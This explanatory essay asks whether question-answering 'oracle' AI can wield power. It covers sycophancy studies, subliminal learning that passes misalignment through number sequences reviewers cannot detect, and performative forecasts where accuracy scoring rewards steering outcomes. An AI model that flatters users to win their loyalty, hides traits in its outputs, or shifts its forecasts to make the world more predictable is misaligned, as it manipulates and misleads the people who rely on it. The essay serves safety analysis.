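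Shopping experiments also suggest that the set-up matters a great deal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 2,000 participants chose among five books, so 20% would have chosen a sponsored one by picking at random. Across five versions of the experiment, the share who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22.4%, indistinguishable from chance, to 61.1%.

Most of the evidence for large effects comes from systems instructed to persuade. It supports the claim that text can change what people do, but it is much weaker evidence about an oracle that only tries to answer the question.

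### Answers that flatter

An answer can also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers call an AI's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily "sycophancy". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 widely used models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 Reddit posts in which forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

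Maier and colleagues object that Reddit is unusually argumentative, so it exaggerates the difference between AI and human advice. But in their own study, where human and AI advisers had similar instructions, 87% of the AI advisers still affirmed what the user was doing, compared with 47% of the human ones.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts,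 participants thought less of a reply if they believed an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

The experiments had no neutral model, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. The "dependence" in the paper's title was measured by people's stated intention to return, not by what they did over the following months.

Even so, the wish to return bears on power-seeking. If users want to keep a system, it becomes harder to switch off, whether or not it chose its answers for that purpose. (How training can produce flattery is a separate question.)

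GPT-4o's conversations won it supporters, whose protests helped keep it in service for about six more months. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the model as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite another campaign.

The campaign isn't evidence that GPT-4o chose its replies to win supporters. People also campaign to bring back discontinued soft drinks, and some users had built their working habits around the model. OpenAI kept control of the final decision throughout.

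### How much survives outside the laboratory

The effects are probably smaller in ordinary life. The persuasion researchers paid their participants, and the political conversations in the study with debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people would argue with a chatbot about government policy for that long in their spare time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

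This objection is weaker for systems that people already ask for advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants said they asked a chatbot about personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never did. The sample is small, and people who sign up for a study of AI advice may use it more than most people do.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites Landes and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. So readers do filter advice, although they may be filtering for answers that sound well reasoned rather than for true ones.

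Readers can also consult other sources. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers gave a random group of patients access to a chatbot and studied their consultations with doctors. The chatbot did not automatically change how the doctors practised, at least at the level of use in the trial, and its effects were concentrated among doctors who had the most room to change their decisions. To that extent, the doctors limited its influence. However, patients with access were less satisfied and said they were less likely to follow medical advice. If an AI's answers make people trust other sources less, those sources are less able to correct the answers.

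The effect of people's actions on the wider world is harder to study. An extra signature matters only if the petition changes something, and the experiments didn't track whether the petitions did. If a system talked to a million people and had a tenth of the 12.8-point effect on signing found in the first petition experiment, it would still add 12,800 signatures. But these averages, like performative power, don't show whether the one person able to release a system would do so.

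Defenders of oracles can point out that a person must still act on an answer before anything happens. This is a safeguard when people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but it helps much less when they can't, or when a machine reads the answer.

### Plans that readers cannot check

In a thought experiment from an online forum, someone asks a superintelligent AI to explain, in text, how to make a perfect battery. In one version, the AI replies that it needs more data and describes some experiments. The person checks them carefully, finds nothing wrong and carries them out. After a few rounds, the world ends. In another version, the AI sends 23 megabytes of factory blueprints and machine programs, people build the factory, and the world also ends.

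The story never explains how the world ends, so it is an illustration, not evidence. One participant in the discussion objected that an AI whose only goal was to write the best explanation it could within a week would have no reason to scheme for more resources, and would just do its best with what it had, even if that meant describing a mediocre battery. This is a reasonable objection to the versions in which the AI stalls, but it doesn't address the blueprints, where the AI answers immediately and the danger comes from what people build.

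The blueprints also don't need to persuade anyone, because the people who asked for them have already decided to build the factory if they trust the source. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 250 hours to read 23 megabytes of plain text, and far longer to check it.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue posted on LessWrong, gives a reason such a plan might be harmful even if the oracle has no aims of its own. It considers a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work, and claims that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources. It also claims that most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them. An oracle that honestly reported a plan from this list would probably report a harmful one. People could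 inspect the plans and reject the bad ones, but they might not recognise them, and might have to read a great many before finding a good one.

A commenter replied by replacing "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster". The argument keeps the same structure, yet chess programs recommend winning moves without harming anybody. So something must make curing cancer different from chess, and the dialogue doesn't establish what. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it is connected to the outside world. That seems plausible, but as the first commenter pointed out, it leaves open how hard or how connected a task must be before the danger begins.

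The dialogue also relies on counting, much as the power-seeking theorems do. The proportion of harmful plans on the list predicts what an oracle will recommend only if the oracle chooses among them solely by whether they work. A model trained on human writing would probably favour the kinds of plans people write down. Further training that rewarded plans only for succeeding could weaken that preference.

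The protection human readers provide also depends on the kind of plan. Proof-checking software can verify a very long mathematical proof, and engineers can test one battery before they build a factory. Nobody can test a reform of the banking system in a comparable way before introducing it.

### When the reader is a machine

Sometimes no person reads an answer before it takes effect. If a company connects a model to software that runs whatever code the model writes, the text works as a command. A machine would also read the output of the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose.

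Less obviously, answers can also have effects as training data, because developers often train new models on text that other models have written. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that such text can pass on a preference it never mentions. They told a "teacher" model to act as if it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384. They discarded any output that wasn't in a strict numerical format, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers. The student showed a much stronger preference for owls, although the numbers contained no mention of them.

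The same method also passed on misalignment, which roughly means behaving in harmful ways the developers would not want. When the teacher was misaligned, the student became misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Traits also passed through computer code and through written reasoning about maths problems. The researchers looked for the traits by reading many examples and by using language models, but neither method reliably found them.

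The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, for example, influenced another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from a different developer. Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. If the student and teacher start from the same parameters, a single, small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. Roughly, training adjusts the student's parameters so that it imitates the numbers, and because the two networks began as copies, the same adjustment makes them more alike in other ways.

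The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to Nature Asia's press summary, the mechanism is still unclear, and traits such as a favourite animal are simple.

Other researchers have questioned how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it is a by-product of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of parameters added to the network. The paper concentrates on models whose parameters are public, because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning method. The results for OpenAI's models are therefore harder to explain or dismiss.

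In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), two student models from the Llama family barely changed, but the researchers could approximately reconstruct the teacher's instruction from the data, even when the student had not picked up the trait. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to screen training data, because a suitable tool can sometimes find what human readers miss.

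*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that positive feelings about subjects such as New York City or Stalin can pass between different families of models through normal-looking text. This may be less mysterious than a preference for owls passing through number sequences, because word choice can convey an attitude.

In the owl experiment, the teacher changed another model's behaviour, but nothing suggests that it chose its numbers for that purpose, and the theorem doesn't require it to. This is still a problem for a low-bandwidth oracle, because someone who checked every number sequence for harm to human readers would have approved them all. The oracle's developers would also have to control which models later train on its answers, especially models that share its base model.

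## Predictions that come true because they are announced

People who read a forecast can still change what happens. If a trusted newspaper reports that a bank is likely to fail, customers may rush to withdraw their money, which may make the bank fail. Researchers call a prediction performative when announcing it changes the probability of what it predicts.

For a yes-or-no event, a single reaction function f can describe the whole effect of announcing a forecast. If the announced probability is p, then f(p) is the event's probability after people have read the forecast and responded to it. If nobody responds, f is constant. The forecast is to some extent self-fulfilling if a higher p makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if a higher p makes it less likely. A forecast with f(p) = p, called a fixed point or self-consistent prediction, is still correct after it is announced.

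### Whether a published forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. According to *Performative Prediction*, he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He thought all predictions about the social world had this problem, unlike predictions of natural events.

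Forecasters could try to allow for the reaction, but every correction seems to need another. Suppose a navigation service forecasts the probability that a road will jam. If it announces 0%, drivers pour in and the road jams with probability 80%. Each extra 10 points in the forecast keeps enough drivers away to lower that probability by 6 points, so a forecast of p makes the probability of a jam f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the service corrects its forecast to 80%, drivers stay away and the probability drops to 32%. If it then announces 32%, the probability rises to 61%. Grunberg and Modigliani recall in *Reflexive Prediction* that this infinite regress first led people to believe that correct public predictions might be impossible.

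But the service can skip the regress by solving p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which gives 50%. If it announces 50%, the road jams with probability 50%.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a number p with f(p) = p exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied election forecasts. For a single probability, the proof uses the gap f(p) − p. At p = 0 the gap can't be negative, because f(0) is a probability and so is at least 0. At p = 1 it can't be positive, because f(1) is at most 1. Since the gap is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves that a list with the same property exists.

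So Morgenstern was wrong if he meant that no correct public forecast could exist, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find one. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. The fixed point is different if everyone believes the forecast than if half the readers ignore it. The theorem's conditions also fail in some economic settings. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

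Continuity can fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose a hospital forecasts the probability that a discharged patient will soon return, and gives extra care to anyone with a forecast of 30% or more. Suppose also that a certain type of patient returns with probability 60% without the extra care and 10% with it. Any forecast of 30% or more then makes the true probability 10%, and any lower forecast makes it 60%. No forecast is correct, because f jumps at the threshold.

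Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can achieve a strict form of calibration even with jumps, provided they can randomise their forecasts and have many similar cases to learn from. In its basic form, calibration means that the event happens in about 30% of the cases given a forecast of 30%. The forecaster needs no knowledge of f at the start, and after n cases the error is roughly proportional to 1/√n. This result is much more useful than an existence proof alone for events that happen often, such as hospital readmissions, but it helps less with a bank run, which may happen only once.

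The hospital example also shows why calibration may not be worth having. The hospital could give a random 40% of these patients a forecast of 29.9% and the other 60% a forecast of 30%. The first group gets no care, and 60% of them return. The second group gets care, and 10% return. Overall, 30% return, so the forecasts look calibrated to anyone who treats 29.9% and 30% as the same number. But the hospital has chosen at random who gets care. Perdomo has a more general result in which a predictor passes every calibration test but explains none of the variation in outcomes.

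Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, object to the search for fixed points whenever a forecast is meant to guide help. A hospital that forecasts a high risk for a patient wants treatment to prove the forecast wrong. Its doctors need to know both the risk without extra care and the risk with it, say 60% and 10%. The objection is weaker for forecasts of prices or elections, where readers mainly want to know what will happen.

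### When several forecasts would come true

The road has only one correct forecast, but other events can have several. If f has a slope below 1 everywhere, it has at most one fixed point. Between two fixed points p and q, f would have to rise by q − p, which is an average slope of 1. Falling reaction functions, like the one for the road, therefore never have more than one fixed point.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is then

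f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The second term is zero at p = 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once announced.

Fixed points differ in what happens after a small mistake. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast slightly off a fixed point, then repeatedly publishes the probability that resulted from its previous forecast. Near the fixed point, each round multiplies the error by roughly the slope of f there. The error shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 1, which makes the fixed point stable, and grows if the slope is above 1.

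| Fixed point | Slope of f | Probability of a run if the forecast is 2 points too high | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 10.9% | −0.325 |
| 60% | 1.225 | 62.4% | −0.673 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 91.2% | −0.325 |

The 60% forecast is correct but unstable, and it separates the other two. If the newspaper first publishes 50%, the probability of a run is 47.6%. Publishing 47.6% lowers it to 44.6%, and after ten rounds it is below 12%. If the newspaper starts at 70%, with the same bank and customers, the forecasts climb towards 90% instead.

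Developers do something similar when they regularly retrain a model on new data. *Performative Prediction* gives conditions under which this retraining settles on a single model. Roughly, the model's influence on the data must be weak compared with how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. In the bank example, the influence is too strong near 60%, so the final prediction depends on the initial one.

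Once retraining has settled, the data no longer give developers any reason to change the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) notes that a developer can check for this using only data from the deployed model. But to find out whether another model would have done better, the developer would have to know how the world would have responded to it. A newspaper that publishes its AI's forecasts of a 90% chance of a bank run, and then sees runs at nine out of ten of those banks, would conclude that its AI is excellent. It would have no evidence that a forecast of 10% would have been just as accurate and would have saved most of the banks.

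Could the newspaper simply ask for the most accurate forecast? Forecasters usually measure accuracy with a proper scoring rule, under which honest reporting gives the best expected score as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, so it is the language-model loss with the sign reversed. An honest forecast of p has an expected score of

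p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

At 10%, the expected logarithmic score is 0.1 · ln 0.1 + 0.9 · ln 0.9 = −0.325. At 90%, the two terms swap places and the total is the same, so the score does not favor either a calm bank or a probable run.

The tie also depends on the two fixed points being equally far from 50%. If the upper one were at 95%, its expected score would be −0.199, and a system that picked the best-scoring honest forecast would announce the run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring fixed point is always the lowest or the highest one, so it would never be the 60%. (Scoring can also reward forecasts that aren't fixed points at all.)

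Bank runs have several fixed points because people copy what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers". He calls people who do the opposite of what they expect from others, like drivers avoiding a busy road, "hermits". In his model, a group consisting only of trackers can make a public prediction correct if they fully believe it, even where no correct private prediction was possible, so the forecaster's main obstacle is credibility.

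Credibility also matters a great deal in the bank example. Suppose there is a 5% chance that nobody notices the forecast, in which case the probability of a run is 10%. The overall probability after a forecast of p is then 0.95 · f(p) + 0.05 · 0.1, and 10% becomes the only fixed point. The other two disappear because f(p) is so close to p around them that slightly weakening the forecast's effect pulls the overall probability below p. But a forecast can be very nearly self-fulfilling without being an exact fixed point. A forecast of 80% would still produce a run with probability 78.5%, and no newspaper could detect an error of 1.5 points from a handful of banks.

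### Forecasts outside the models

Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts occur in many fields, though the examples often show the mechanism better than they measure its size. Simon considered how an election forecast may partly fulfill itself, if voters switch to the predicted winner, or partly defeat itself, if they rally to the predicted loser. Zezulka and Genin mention that epidemic forecasts can defeat themselves when people who read them limit their contact with others.

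In lending, a prediction can instead help cause the outcome it forecasts. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which raises the borrower's costs and may cause the default. They contrast the mortality models that can lead doctors to withdraw treatment with readmission models, where a high-risk forecast triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. So even within one hospital, f can slope upwards for one model and downwards for another, depending on how the staff respond to the prediction.

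These effects may not show up in a model's past accuracy. Zezulka and Genin discuss a model, based on a 1997 Pittsburgh study, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with a history of asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to admit, they would have sent asthmatics home, and acting on the low-risk forecasts would have made them false.

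The doctors in that case would have noticed something was wrong, but a self-fulfilling error is harder to catch. In Swiss employment records, Zezulka and Genin found that workers at high risk of long-term unemployment had been less likely to get places in the most effective training programmes, although they stood to benefit most. Suppose officials withheld training from people with high predicted risk because they thought it would be wasted on them. Many would stay unemployed, and the officials could take this as proof that the forecasts were right and nothing else could have happened.

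The search-engine experiment is a better source for a measured effect than these cases. A search engine ranks links partly by predicting what people will want, and a link loses clicks when it moves down. This is good evidence that predictions can partly fulfil themselves when they also control what people see first. We can't learn from the experiment how strongly people would react to a published probability of a war or a bank failure, and the bank example suggests that the strength of the reaction determines whether there is more than one fixed point.

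### Why several fixed points leave a choice

When there are several fixed points, asking an oracle for a correct forecast doesn't settle its answer, as it would with only one. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes, who co-wrote the bank-run paper with others, imagine a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. Whether it predicts a rise or a fall, people trade on the prediction and make it come true, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one it predicts.

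If we want the oracle to choose the prediction that is better for people, its developers have to specify what is better and get the system to aim for it. Oracles were attractive because they seemed to make this task unnecessary. Rubi and Johannes regard this task as the same problem that arises with an AI that acts directly.

This matters for the claim that an oracle has no power. By publishing a single probability, the newspaper's AI could decide whether a bank probably survives or probably fails. It could do this without publishing a false number, so checking its answers for honesty wouldn't reveal this influence.

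This is not yet steering, because which fixed point the system reports might depend on the random starting values of its parameters or the order of its training data. Customers would lose their bank whether or not the choice was accidental, but accidents wouldn't consistently favour any outcome across thousands of questions, whereas a system with some criterion for choosing would.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

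Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes removing the system's choice of answer while leaving the answer's influence in place. He argues that this influence isn't a fault, because people consult oracles to act on the answers. He also rejects asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because somebody will read it.

Heitzig's example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also see the answer, which will affect how hard everybody works and how much money comes in. Announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 makes that probability come true. Announcing 0.8 does too, but only precariously, like 60% in the bank example. He wants the oracle to report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that people fix in advance.

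The rule needs a definition of self-consistency for sets. When the oracle announces a set C, the resulting probability is f(C). Requiring only that f(C) lie in C is too weak, because {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement and neither contains the other, so the oracle still has to choose between them. The whole range from 0 to 1 also always meets it, but gives the founder no information.

Heitzig's stronger definition takes account of how people read a set. Someone who hears "between 10% and 40%" may decide to act as if the answer were 10%, or "between 20% and 30%". A set is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result from readers adopting some part of it:

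C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

So the answer stays true however a reader narrows it down, and some reading would bring about each value in it. The empty set ∅ is a subset of every set, and Heitzig interprets it as the oracle declining to answer. The probability f(∅) is therefore a baseline, and every strongly self-consistent set must contain it.

The oracle reports the smallest such set. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that this set exists, because a larger C has more parts, which can only add possible results. Unlike the 1954 proof, the theorem doesn't require f to be continuous. When the question isn't performative, the smallest set contains just one number, the ordinary forecast.

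To compute the answer, Heitzig starts from the empty set and keeps adding results. He assumes that the startup has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle says nothing, and that an ambiguous answer pulls the chance back towards 0.4. The first steps, rounded to two decimals, are:

1. The reaction to no answer gives {0.40}.
2. Announcing 0.40 would lead to 0.31, so the set becomes {0.40, 0.31}.
3. Announcing 0.31 alone would lead to 0.23, and announcing both values would lead to 0.27, so the set becomes {0.40, 0.31, 0.27, 0.23}.

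The process ends with every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40. It never reaches the optimistic forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9, because the baseline of 0.4 is below the unstable point at 0.8 and the steps therefore lead downwards.

A set with gaps is awkward to report, so Heitzig also describes a version that only allows intervals. If f is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and the reaction to an announced range always lies within the reactions to the single values in it, the interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated forecasting from the baseline would reach. For the founder, that interval is 0.10 to 0.40.

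Heitzig thinks it is fair for the interval version to leave out 0.9, which would also have come true, because someone who honestly starts from the baseline won't get there. He also offers an even-handed variant, which reports the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every single value that would come true. For the founder, this is everything from 0.10 to 0.90. He leaves open which version is better, so the designers still have to choose, and their choice determines whether the founder hears about her good prospects. They at least make this choice once, in public and before anyone asks a question.

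The even-handed answer also gives the founder little information. If she hears "between 10% and 90%", her actual chance of success is about 41%. The oracle can calculate that figure, but announcing it as a single number would make it wrong, because her chance would fall to about 32%. A wide range is still enough for some purposes. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail for AI agents could refuse an action, or refer it to someone else, when the highest probability of harm in the set is too high.

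Heitzig's calculations use an invented reaction function, and nobody knows whether real founders would respond to a set as he assumes. The method is also weak because the oracle has to estimate what would follow from many answers it will never give, and only the answer it does give leads to an outcome that anyone can check. Heitzig lists this estimation as an open question. His design separates the network that estimates f from the search that finds the set, and trains the network only for accuracy. But a network biased towards some outcomes could still influence the answer by skewing estimates that nobody can test.

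The baseline is one of those estimates whenever the oracle answers, and a small change in it can change the interval a lot. In the bank example, a baseline of 59% would give an interval from 10% to 59%, while a baseline of 61% would give one from 61% to 90%.

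## Why scoring a predictor on accuracy can reward steering

A fixed point is a forecast that is accurate once people have reacted to it. An oracle that announces one gives its readers a true number, even if its choice of fixed point decides whether a bank survives. A system that picks the forecast with the best expected score will usually announce something else, because it will shift its forecast in whatever direction makes the event easier to predict. The scoring rule determines what such a system would gain, but not whether training produces one.

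### Why certainty pays

Besides the logarithmic score from the bank example, the best-known proper scoring rule is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score. Let y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the announced probability. Then

quadratic score = −(y − p)²

Zero is the best possible score under either rule. An 80% forecast has a quadratic score of −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't.

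If the event's true probability is q, the expected quadratic score is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² penalizes error and is zero when the forecast is honest. The term q(1 − q) is the variance of the outcome, a penalty for unpredictability that remains however good the forecaster is. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this split to explain when the score stops rewarding honest forecasts. If nobody reacts to the forecast, q is fixed, so the forecaster can only reduce the error. If q depends on the forecast, the forecaster can also reduce the variance by making the outcome more certain.

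| True probability | Expected quadratic score of an honest forecast | Expected logarithmic score of an honest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 75% | −0.188 | −0.562 |
| 90% | −0.09 | −0.325 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −0.056 |

Any strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike has the same pattern, with the worst expected score at 50%. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats the grimmest version of the worry, that dead people are more predictable than living ones. A forecast that is off by a few points won't kill anyone by itself, but the score would reward a more powerful system for steering further toward predictable outcomes.

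### A forecast that scores better by being wrong

Suppose announcing a probability of p makes the true probability f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p. Readers react mildly, so raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true probability by 2.5 points. The only fixed point is 0.6, where the expected quadratic score is −0.24.

If the forecaster announces 0.65 instead, the true probability becomes 0.6125. The error of 0.0375 costs about 0.0014, but the variance falls from 0.24 to about 0.2373. The expected score improves to −0.23875. No other report does better, because putting f(p) in place of q turns the expected score into

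−0.5p² + 0.65p − 0.45

which is a parabola with its peak at p = 0.65.

The penalty for error grows with the square of the error, so a small exaggeration loses less in accuracy than it gains in certainty. Announcing 0.61 loses 0.00006 in accuracy and gains 0.0005 in certainty. The forecaster stops at 0.65 because each further step would lose more than it gains.

With stronger reactions there may be no such stopping point. If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the honest forecast is still 0.6, but the expected score is now −0.3 + 0.1p, which rises until p = 1. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting that the event is certain. The event's true probability is then 0.8, so one in five of these "certain" events fails to happen, but the expected score is −0.2, compared with −0.24 for the honest forecast.

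The next table keeps the honest forecast at 0.6 and varies the slope of f, which measures how strongly readers react.

| Slope of f | Best report | Resulting probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.011 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.6125 | 0.0375 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the forecast raised the event's probability from 60% to 96%, yet it is off by only four points. Someone who checked forecasts against outcomes would worry more about the row above, where the forecast had less effect on the outcome.

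The logarithmic score gives similar results when reactions are mild. At a slope of 0.25, the best report is about 0.646. At a slope of 0.5, the logarithmic score stops the forecaster from claiming certainty, because a forecast of 100% scores minus infinity if it is wrong. The best report is about 0.82, and the true probability becomes 0.71.

If the honest forecast is below 50%, the same incentive pushes the report down. If readers react against the forecast, the forecaster gains by understating the probability. For example, with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the best report is 0.575, which raises the true probability from 0.6 to 0.6125.

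This also breaks the tie in the bank example, where honest forecasts of 10% and 90% scored equally well. A forecaster that can announce any number does best under the quadratic score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the actual probability of a run 94.6%.

### Optimal and stable predictions

The 2020 paper that founded this field, *Performative Prediction* (the later survey has the same title), separates two things that people might mean by the best prediction. Write S(p, q) for the expected score of announcing p when the true probability is q. Then

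p is performatively optimal if no other p′ has a higher S(p′, f(p′))

p is performatively stable if no other p′ has a higher S(p′, f(p))

The definitions differ only in the last term. The search for an optimal prediction scores each candidate against the world that candidate would create, while the search for a stable prediction keeps the world as the current forecast has made it and looks for a forecast that fits it better. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points.

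The paper illustrates the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The coin's probability differs from 50% by μ plus ε times the forecast's difference from 50%. The stable forecast then differs from 50% by μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one by μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.075 and ε = 0.25, these differences are 0.1 and 0.15, which give the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.65 above.

After a forecast of 0.65, the event happens only 61.25% of the time, so repeated retraining would move a model that starts at 0.65 back towards the stable forecast of 0.6. A system that maximises its score would keep announcing 0.65, because it accounts for how each forecast changes the outcome and would expect a lower score from announcing 0.6.

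Machine-learning researchers have often treated the optimum as the goal. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, observe that stable models can have a much higher loss than optimal ones, and they develop algorithms that reduce this loss directly. That makes sense for a company that wants good results from its model and doesn't mind influencing its customers to get them. It would be the wrong aim for an oracle, since the extra score comes from steering. The original paper proves that stable and optimal models lie close together when the influence is weak and the loss is suitably well behaved, which is somewhat reassuring.

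### How large the errors can be

Oesterheld and colleagues show that these examples are typical. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction function for which that forecast is the only fixed point but some other report scores better. More broadly, they prove that for a randomly drawn smooth reaction function, under mild conditions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

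For a single probability, the reason takes only a few lines. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast p, which is −p(1 − p) for the quadratic rule. Every smooth proper scoring rule can be written so that the expected score of announcing p is

G(p) + G′(p) · (f(p) − p)

At the best report, unless it is 0 or 1, the derivative of this expression must be zero. Working that out gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p) / G″(p)

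So the error equals the forecast's influence times the slope of the honest-score curve, divided by the curve's curvature. The slope measures how much the forecaster gains from a more certain world. The curvature measures how heavily the rule penalizes small errors. In the first example, the influence is 0.25, the slope at 0.65 is 0.3 and the curvature is 2, so the error is 0.25 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.0375, as before.

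An honest report has no error, so it can be the best report only if the right-hand side is zero. That requires either that readers don't react to small changes around that forecast or that the honest-score curve is flat there. Under the quadratic rule, the curve is flat only at 50%.

With more than two outcomes, the same expression gives an upper bound on the error if we use the forecast's largest influence in any direction. Under the quadratic rule, the bound for a yes-or-no event is at most half the influence. For example, if raising the forecast by ten points can move the probability by at most one point, the best report is off by at most five points. The distance from the fixed point can be larger than the error, but if the influence is below 1, that distance is at most the bound divided by one minus the influence.

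To see how errors compare with these bounds, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for questions with five possible outcomes. They found the best report under the quadratic rule for 948 of them and abandoned the rest because the computation took too long. The average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10, which is about how far off a forecast is if it is seven percentage points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another. The middle half of the distances fell between 0.042 and 0.138. The researchers conclude that errors above 5–10% are common in this setting.

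The reaction functions were randomly generated, though, and nobody has measured such functions for readers of real forecasts. Many published forecasts probably have almost no influence, and for those the formula predicts almost no error.

### Changing the score

The error formula suggests reducing the error with a scoring rule whose slope is small compared with its curvature everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such rules exist for yes-or-no questions. If the slope of the honest-score curve is e^(Kp) for some large number K, the curvature is K times as large, so the error can't exceed the influence divided by K.

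The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. Suppose the influence is 0.25 and the designers will accept an error of one percentage point. They then need K = 25, and a small mistake near 75% lowers the expected score about 270,000 times as much as the same mistake near 25%. A model trained on this score might learn to forecast well in one range and hardly at all in the other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has stakes that grow exponentially, so a different rule would not avoid the problem. The exponential rule also gives higher scores to higher honest forecasts, so in the bank example it would favour the run, or the bank's survival if the designers asked for that probability instead.

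No such repair exists for three or more outcomes. For any proper scoring rule, some reaction functions make the highest-scoring report wrong by an amount that shrinks only in proportion to the report's influence.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a proper scoring rule. The forecaster incurs a penalty if an audit detects a misreport, and larger misreports are more likely to be detected. This reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. In the first example, an expected penalty of twice the squared misreport lowers the best report from 0.65 to 0.61. Larger penalties bring it closer to 0.6 but never all the way.

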